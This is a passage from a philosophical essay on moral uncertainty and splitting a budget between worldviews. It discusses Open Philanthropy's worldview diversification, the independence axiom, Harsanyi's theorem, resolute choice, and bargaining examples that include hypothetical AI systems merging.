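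The earlier donor with p = 0.51 gets the same result. The health representative expects an oracle to raise its share of the budget from 51% to 100%, so it will accept a fee of up to 49%. The future-generations representative would accept up to 51%. Both therefore agree to any fee below 49%, which is also the maximiser's limit.

When advice is imperfect, a maximiser will pay more for it than a donor who intends to go on sharing her budget. Suppose the credences are even and the advice is right 80% of the time. A maximiser follows the advice, which raises the true theory's expected share from 0.5 to 0.8, so she will pay up to 37.5% of her budget for it. Under an ownership theory, the donor would still give a fifth of her money to the side that the advice went against. The true theory's expected share would then be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and its representative would pay only about 26%.

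### Why values might differ from facts

Almost nobody thinks that a gambler should give each possible result of a race its own budget and choose bets by bargaining between them. If uncertainty about values should be treated like uncertainty about facts, bargaining must be wrong for both. Besides his point that moral errors do not average out, Lloyd has a more general argument against treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike.

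Some moral theories are neutral about risk and others are cautious, so an agent may be unsure how to treat uncertain facts. If uncertain values should be treated the same way as uncertain facts, she must also be unsure how to treat uncertain values. She then needs a way to handle that second doubt, which raises the same question again, and so on without end. Rejecting the analogy between values and facts stops the regress at the first step, because she can then be certain that the property rights theory is the right response to moral uncertainty, whatever she thinks about risk.

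But few people could be certain of that. Someone who has read both sides may give some credence to bargaining and some to maximising V, and she then faces a similar regress without assuming that values are analogous to facts. The argument shows that if the analogy fails, one way of generating the regress fails too. This does not favour bargaining over maximising, since a convinced maximiser can stop at the same point.

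The case for a difference is stronger when the hypotheses have no common unit, since bargaining doesn't need one. Lloyd needs the units to be incomparable to answer an objection he discusses. Suppose an agent moves all her credence from U2 to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times as much. His theory doesn't distinguish between the two versions, so the shares stay the same. If the comparison is meaningful, this seems to ignore most of what is at stake, so he denies that such comparisons between moral theories are possible. Anyone who thinks they are possible in some cases, such as between the donor's two hypotheses about benefits to people, will have to accept this insensitivity as a drawback of the theory.

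### A funder with several worldviews

The best-known practical example of such sharing comes from the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which directs the giving of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, by its co-founder Karnofsky, set out a policy of putting substantial resources behind each worldview the organisation found plausible. One dispute behind the policy was whether a chicken has almost no moral significance compared with a human, 1–10% as much, or a comparable amount. The answer could decide whether most of the money should go to people or to farm animals.

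The organisation's main reasons for dividing its budget were strong uncertainty between worldviews and diminishing returns. It did not claim to be avoiding risk, since a philanthropist who achieves nothing suffers no special penalty comparable to a company's bankruptcy. It also argued that people with different values, not yet knowing whose values the money would serve, might agree to divide it. Armstrong used a similar imaginary agreement to defend his robot's all-in policy. The two arguments can be consistent, because each party expects more from sharing when returns diminish, and slightly more from the all-in rule when returns are linear.

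In a later update, Open Philanthropy described dividing its capital into buckets. One bucket might aim for the greatest impact according to a worldview that prioritises the long-term future, and another according to one that prioritises the near term. Each bucket would have its own standard for which grants were good enough, instead of a single benchmark for the whole organisation. Open Philanthropy was also open to spending significant sums on research into the merits of the worldviews.

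Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that fixed shares imply inconsistent relative values from year to year and from cause to cause. Suppose a funder gives half its budget to health and half to climate every year. This year the whole budget would buy 3 units of health or 1 unit of climate benefit, and next year it would buy 1 or 3. Over the two years, equal shares achieve 2 units of each. Giving health the whole budget this year and climate the whole budget next year would achieve 3 units of each. Sempere accepts that trading between worldviews could fix this, as Lloyd's contracts do, but regards it as a hack and suspects a deeper problem. He also warns that finding such trades takes a lot of work comparing causes. Much of the appeal of fixed shares is that they avoid that work.

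Philosophers have written little about the practice. Kaczmarek and colleagues know of one exception, a short critical discussion in *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2024), by Greaves, MacAskill, Mogensen and Thomas. The desire in the title could make splitting attractive to an individual donor, who may want to be sure that her own gift did some good. If she cares only about how much good is done, by anyone, she has less reason to hedge, because thousands of other people already fund both causes and will still do so if she gives everything to one.

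When Karnofsky left in 2024, Open Philanthropy still listed worldview diversification among the ideas central to how it chose causes. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, says that it finds several worldviews plausible and none clearly better than the rest, but that smaller donors, or those with more conviction, can reasonably focus on a single area. Proportionality doesn't explain the exception for smaller donors, since 49% of the budget would go to a theory with 49% of the credence whether the budget was £100 or £1 billion. Diminishing returns do explain it, as they did for the private donor and the foundation. To that extent, the largest example of sharing between worldviews is what an organisation of its size would do if it were maximising V.

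## Whether insisting on a share is irrational

Some agents want every credible hypothesis to get a share of the budget even when splitting it adds no expected value, as it would for a large funder with diminishing returns. Whether such an agent is irrational depends partly on what it does with a good it cannot divide.

Suppose the donor can fund either a clinic or a sea wall, and half of either would be useless. The clinic scores 1 under U1 and 0 under U2, the sea wall scores 0 under U1 and 1 under U2, and she gives the two hypotheses equal credence. If she treats them as bargaining parties that each score 0 without an agreement, she picks the option with the highest product of expected scores. That product is 1 × 0 = 0 for the clinic and 0 × 1 = 0 for the sea wall. If she tosses a coin to choose between them, each hypothesis has an expected score of 0.5, and the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.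 She therefore prefers the coin toss to either of its outcomes.

An expected-utility maximiser cannot have that preference, because a mixture never has higher expected utility than the best option in it. If her credence in U1 were 0.51, she would toss a coin weighted 51 to 49 under the bargaining rule, while a maximiser would build the clinic.

### The independence axiom

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists four axioms that together lead to expected utility theory. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two prospects. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Independence requires that the agent's preference or indifference between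 two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option at the same probability.

The donor violates the last of these, independence. She is indifferent between the clinic and the sea wall, since both have a product of 0. Mixing each with an even chance of the clinic leaves the clinic unchanged and turns the sea wall into the coin toss. Independence requires her to be indifferent between these two as well, but she prefers the toss.

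The axiom is attractive in many cases. In the lecture slides *Randomization and Fairness*, Segal imagines a game show in which the host tosses a coin. On tails, you win whatever is in a locked box. On heads, a charity gives a million dollars to the schools of one of two counties, and you choose which. If you don't care which county gets the money, it seems you shouldn't care which of the two gambles you face. But Segal also asks whether flipping a coin is a good idea when you have one free ticket to Hawaii and two children whom you love equally. It is easy to say yes, but if yes means that flipping is better than simply choosing a child, it conflicts with the principle behind the answer about the counties.

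Like the product-maximiser, a donor with logarithmic utility in money splits a divisible budget evenly when her credences are even, but she does not violate the axiom. The two differ only in how they rank lotteries. The table compares three prospects for a divisible budget.

| Prospect | Expected logarithm | Product of expected shares |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 split | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 90/10 split, in either direction | −1.20 | 0.09 |
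| Coin toss between 90/10 and 10/90 | −1.20 | 0.25 |

The logarithmic donor scores each final division and then averages over the toss, so she values the toss as much as either of its results. The product-maximiser first averages each hypothesis's share over the toss and then multiplies the averages, so she values the toss as much as an even split. Kelly betting follows the logarithmic donor's method. It maximises an ordinary expected utility and obeys independence, though continuity fails if some outcome leaves nothing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An agent can therefore insist on sharing a divisible budget without violating independence, and the conflict arises only when it values the lottery itself.

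### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, one prospect is better overall than another exactly when it has the higher weighted sum of individual utilities. His theorem assumes that each person's good and overall good both satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes ex ante Pareto, the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

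We can adapt Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof to the trustee with two sisters. The elder might get a bicycle and the younger a violin. In one prospect, there is an even chance that both get their presents and an even chance that neither does. In another, exactly one of them gets her present, and each is equally likely to be the lucky one. Each sister has an even chance of her present in both prospects, so by ex ante Pareto the prospects are equally good. If W is the overall value of an outcome, expected utility theory gives

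½·W(both) + ½·W(neither) = ½·W(elder only) + ½·W(younger only)

If we set W(neither) to 0, the value of serving both sisters is the sum of the values of serving each: W(both) = W(elder only) + W(younger only). An egalitarian might object that the first prospect is better because it never gives only one sister a present, but that means rejecting ex ante Pareto.

The economist Peter Diamond made a different objection in 1967. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, explain it with a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think that a planner should hold a fair lottery. But if the kidney is worth 1 to either patient, giving it to the first yields 1 + 0, giving it to the second yields 0 + 1, and the lottery yields ½ + ½. The sums are equal, so by Harsanyi's theorem the lottery is no better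 than simply giving the kidney to either patient. Diamond thought that giving it to one patient without a lottery denied the other a "fair shake".

Segal lists two replies from Harsanyi. The first is that a lottery does not produce equality, since one patient still gets the kidney and the other does not. This is true, but Diamond was concerned with how the chances are distributed. The second is that planners who find a lottery morally easier are fooling themselves, because they don't have to follow its result. The philosopher John Broome suggested counting fairness as part of the outcome. Getting a kidney after a fair draw is then a different outcome from getting it by favouritism, and a preference for the lottery no longer conflicts with the axioms. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but they point out that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes, and whether one can do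 so without contradiction. Broome's reply also makes the axioms less demanding, since almost any preference could be made consistent with them by describing the outcomes finely enough.

They favour a theory on which chances are goods, and a 50% chance of a kidney can be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney. If the kidney is worth 1 and a 50% chance of it is worth 0.6, a lottery between the two patients is worth 1.2 in total, compared with 1 for giving the kidney directly to either of them. The planner could then prefer the lottery just by adding up what each patient gets.

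Rejecting independence is not enough to justify the toss. *On The Independence Axiom* lists several theories that do without it, including betweenness theories. On these, a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either, so an agent cannot prefer a coin toss between them. Rank-dependent theories let an agent give extra weight to the worst results. But Bradley and Stefánsson note that a planner who applies such a theory to her own choices must still treat two options as equally good if their results are equally good however the coin lands. She therefore cannot have Diamond's preference either.

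Segal and Epstein developed a theory that does allow it. They replace independence with the weaker requirement that swapping two equally good options between the sides of a biased coin makes no difference. With even credences, the product rule satisfies this in the donor's case, because a 70/30 lottery between the clinic and the sea wall has a product of 0.21 whichever has the 70% chance.

### Why not toss again?

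Suppose the donor tosses her coin and it selects the sea wall. Choosing the sea wall for certain has a product of 0, while tossing again has a product of 0.25. By the same reasoning that led her to toss the coin the first time, she should toss it again, and this will still be true whatever the second toss selects. If each toss wastes 1% of the good that the remaining budget can do, then after 69 tosses she will have lost half the good her original budget could have done, and she will still have the same reason to toss again.

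*On The Independence Axiom* explains how the economist Peter Hammond generalised this kind of difficulty in 1988. He considered agents that make a series of choices. A dynamically consistent agent carries out the plan it made at the start. A consequentialist agent, in this technical sense, lets each choice depend only on what can still happen. Hammond showed that an agent with both properties must satisfy independence, so the donor who prefers the toss must give up one of those properties.

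Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, describe three ways such an agent might choose. A myopic agent does whatever looks best at each moment, so it would keep tossing. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. A sophisticated donor would foresee that she would reject every result, so she might choose a project outright or ask someone else to toss the coin and sign the contract. A resolute agent makes a plan and keeps to it. *On The Independence Axiom* recommends resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed at length. The resolute donor tosses once and builds whatever the coin selects, so nobody can charge her for further tosses.

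*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that an agent that keeps to a plan has to remember which lottery it is carrying out, whereas an expected-utility maximiser can treat each decision afresh. Memory alone does not give the agent a reason to stop after one draw, but in the kidney case there is an obvious reason, because both patients have had their chance. A second draw would take away what the winner had fairly won and give the loser a second chance that the winner never had. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that valuing equal chances is rationally permissible, though not required, and that dynamic consistency does not undermine it.

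### A couple who keep to their plan

Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom and defends a resolute policy with the example of a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would move to Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job he badly wants in California, which is about as good for Alice as Boston. They decide to go to California if he gets the job. If he doesn't, they will go to Atlanta, because Bob already does very well out of the plan as a whole.

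Garrabrant gives no utilities, so suppose Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 1, 4 and 10 to Bob and 3, 2 and 2 to Alice. Suppose also that the couple maximise the product of their expected utilities.

| Plan | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 2.2 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 2 | 17.6 |

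The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta when each is certain, but prefer Atlanta when each is mixed with an 80% chance of California, so they violate independence. If they maximised the sum instead, they would prefer Boston both times.

Suppose Bob's job falls through, and the couple are offered a switch to Boston for a penny. A couple who considered only what was still possible would pay. Garrabrant's couple refuse, because they still give weight to the possibility in which Bob got the job. Garrabrant calls this being updateless, which means acting on the policy one would have chosen before the news arrived. He thinks even a couple who never discussed what to do if the job fell through should work out what they would have agreed to and do that.

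A reader of the essay objected that if Bob paid Alice enough to compensate her for choosing Boston, both might prefer that to Atlanta. Garrabrant replied that he assumes efficient compensation is impossible, as it may be for a decision this large. Another reader proposed treating Boston after a promising job offer as a different outcome from Boston without one, which is Broome's strategy again. The couple's choices then fit an ordinary utility function, and the example no longer counts against independence.

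A further problem with the hypothetical version of the argument is that the imaginary agreement could have almost any date, and the choice of date determines where the couple live. With the numbers above, they favour Atlanta as the fallback only if the chance of California is above 5/9. They would therefore choose Atlanta if they planned when the chance was 80%, but Boston if they imagine having planned a month earlier, when it was 50%. Garrabrant's defence is much stronger for couples who really did agree on something, because an actual agreement has a definite date.

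He also thinks that a single person can reasonably treat her different kinds of preferences the way the couple treat each other. Whether the argument also extends to hypotheses about value is a separate question.

### A merger that one side would refuse

A group can also want a lottery because its members may refuse to join without one. In the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) observes that two companies can cooperate by trading or by merging. Trade requires bargaining and enforcing contracts, and a merger avoids some of this. Two AI systems face the same choice, and a merger might suit them better than it suits companies. They could build a third system to pursue a weighted sum of their goals, and give it everything they own.

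A later post, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), describes two systems that could not agree to this. One gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same utility function for staples. At most one of them can reach 60%, and both could end up with 0, either by fighting a destructive war or by dividing the universe equally.

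Suppose the two systems' combined resources would give them a 90% chance of filling enough of the universe with paperclips, or an 89% chance of doing so with staples. A merged system that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue only paperclips. If the staple system knew this in advance, it would refuse to merge. Choosing the goal by a fair coin toss would give the two systems chances of 45% and 44.5%, which both might accept. But these add up to 0.895, less than the 0.90 from pursuing paperclips, so the merged maximiser would never choose the toss. Dai concludes that two rational systems may be willing to merge only into one that is irrational under standard decision theory, and that the theory needs a wider notion of rationality for agents that represent groups.

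Dai adds a case where the two systems disagree about facts. They find a safe, and each guess at its combination costs a dollar. The contents are worth 3 to each system, and the dollar would otherwise be worth 2. Each system is 90% confident in its own guess, so each expects 2.7 from trying it. A merged system that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance and value it at 1.35. Since that is less than 2, it would try neither guess, so the original systems would again refuse to merge.

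One answer to the paperclip case is that the systems should toss the coin before they merge. They pool their resources, toss a coin that both trust, and build an ordinary maximiser with the winner's goal. The new system satisfies every axiom, and so do the original two, since each prefers a good chance of success to a war. The coin need not be fair. If the paperclip system would win a war with probability 0.5 and the staple system with probability 0.3, both would gain from any coin that gave paperclips a chance between about 56% and 66%.

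### Ngo's cake

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a similar problem in 2025 while seeking a theory of agents made up of smaller agents. His Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and each values every extra cake as much as the last. If they merge into a single expected-utility maximiser, then by Harsanyi's theorem it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever has the greater weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care how it divides the cake, and the slightest incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them. Ngo finds the merger unsatisfactory whatever the weights. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide who gets the greater weight, but an expected-utility maximiser cannot prefer the toss to both of its possible results, and whoever lost would have a strong reason to back out.

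Some readers replied that Ngo had not taken linear utility seriously. If Alice values the hundredth cake as much as the first, she should be glad to trade a guaranteed number of cakes for an even chance of slightly more than double. Suppose Alice and Bob could each make 100 cakes alone, but together could make 210 for whichever of them turned out to be easier to supply. If each is equally likely to be that person, both expect 105 cakes from merging. This resembles Armstrong's agreement between advocates who don't yet know which hypothesis will lead, except that Alice and Bob exist and can sign it.

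A more general reply is that every efficient merger maximises some weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities. Consider a graph of the possible mergers, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Because they can also toss coins to choose between mergers, the Pareto frontier never curves inward. At each point on the frontier, a straight line touches it without crossing it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Where the frontier curves, only one point maximises the weighted sum. Where it is flat, as with the cakes, all the points on the flat part tie, and a coin toss can select which maximiser to build. Dai's case also has a flat frontier, running from a 90% chance of paperclips to an 89% chance of staples.

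This removes much of the conflict between fairness and the axioms, because the merged agent can be indifferent about the toss while its founders insist on it. But it doesn't show that the weighted sum explains the agreement, since the sum doesn't determine how the gains are divided when the trade-offs are linear. One defender of Garrabrant's approach treats Harsanyi's theorem as an impossibility result because, in that case, no set of weights makes the merged agent prefer the compromise its founders would negotiate.

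Ngo accepts the idealised argument but denies that real agents can rely on it. Alice and Bob can lie about what they want. Each may object to making the other a dictator, even one who promises to consider both their interests, because nothing would enforce the promise. So each will want to keep some power, even though this sometimes leads to inconsistent decisions, just as countries accept some inefficiency from democratic competition. When two people divide a cake, letting one cut and the other choose works even if they don't trust each other.

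A critic suggested that AI systems could trust each other if they jointly supervised the construction of their successor, so that both could see what it would do. Ngo replied that this works only if they can read the successor's goal from its code, which they can't do if it is an uninterpretable neural network. Even with readable goals, an agent might improve its bargaining position by making itself furious whenever it got too little cake. These are reasons for groups to keep separate centres of power, but they do not show that a single agent with all the power and no doubts about its own honesty should prefer a coin toss.

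### From people to hypotheses

The patients, the couple, the two AI systems and the cake lovers all have something to lose. A patient without a kidney may die, and the staple system can keep its resources if the terms don't suit it. The future-generations hypothesis can't lose or withhold anything. If it is false, nothing is lost when the donor builds the clinic, and if it is true, the people who lose are those who will live in the next century.

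Harsanyi's theorem applies to hypotheses as well as to people. Suppose U1 and U2 each rank prospects by their expected scores, the donor's ranking satisfies the four axioms, and she prefers whatever both hypotheses prefer (the Pareto assumption). By the theorem, she must then maximise a weighted sum of U1 and U2. The theorem doesn't require the weights to be her credences, but with linear returns she will spend everything on one cause whatever the weights, unless the two causes tie. The Pareto assumption is at least as plausible for hypotheses as it is for people. If she is sure that one of the hypotheses is right, and both rank one prospect above another, she knows that the correct hypothesis does.

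Diamond's objection to the theorem does not apply so easily here. He favours a lottery because two people have equal claims, and the donor's hypotheses have no claims. She may believe that people alive today and people born later have equally strong claims on her, and that fairness gives both groups a right to a chance. But that belief is a view about value, so it belongs in a third hypothesis or in corrected versions of U1 and U2. It would favour a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims rather than by her credences of 51% and 49% in the two hypotheses.

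The argument from refusal is weaker, because a hypothesis cannot refuse to merge. Ngo thinks of a mind as containing competing goals, and this is partly true of real donors. Someone who cares about climate but gives it nothing may become discouraged. If that made her 3 percentage points more likely to abandon next year's gift, she would lose about 0.015 in expected value, more than the 0.01 that an even split loses when p = 0.51. A maximiser can count this like any other consequence, without changing her rule.

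Garrabrant's argument about plans still holds, but its conclusion is now more limited. It shows that a donor who values a lottery need not pay for endless tosses, so the threat of exploitation does not prove her irrational. It doesn't give her a reason to value the lottery. Bob accepts Atlanta partly because he had a good chance of California, where his welfare would have been real. But if the future-generations hypothesis is correct, the donor's willingness to build a sea wall had the coin landed differently does not benefit the people who live without one.

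People can prefer known chances even when no one stands to be treated unfairly. Imagine an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a prize for guessing the colour of the next ball. If you bet on red, your chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1. If you let a fair coin choose the colour, your chance is exactly one half whatever the urn contains. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that valuing this kind of certainty is also permissible, and they explain it in the same way as the preference for a fair lottery. Similarly, if the donor builds the clinic, she funds the right cause only if U1 is right. If she lets a fair coin decide, she has a one-half chance of funding the right cause whichever hypothesis is true, even if her credences are badly mistaken. At p = 0.51, using the coin lowers her expected value by only 0.01.

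A planner can tell the losing patient that she had her chance, but once the coin lands, the donor is back where she started, about to spend everything on a cause that may be the wrong one. Sticking to her plan would stop her from tossing again, though it is less clear what she would be honouring by doing so.

If the budget is divisible, she can avoid this difficulty by splitting it evenly, which gives her the same protection without a coin toss to abide by afterwards. Preferring the even split at p = 0.51 breaks none of the four axioms, provided she values a certain half-success slightly more than a 51% chance of complete success.
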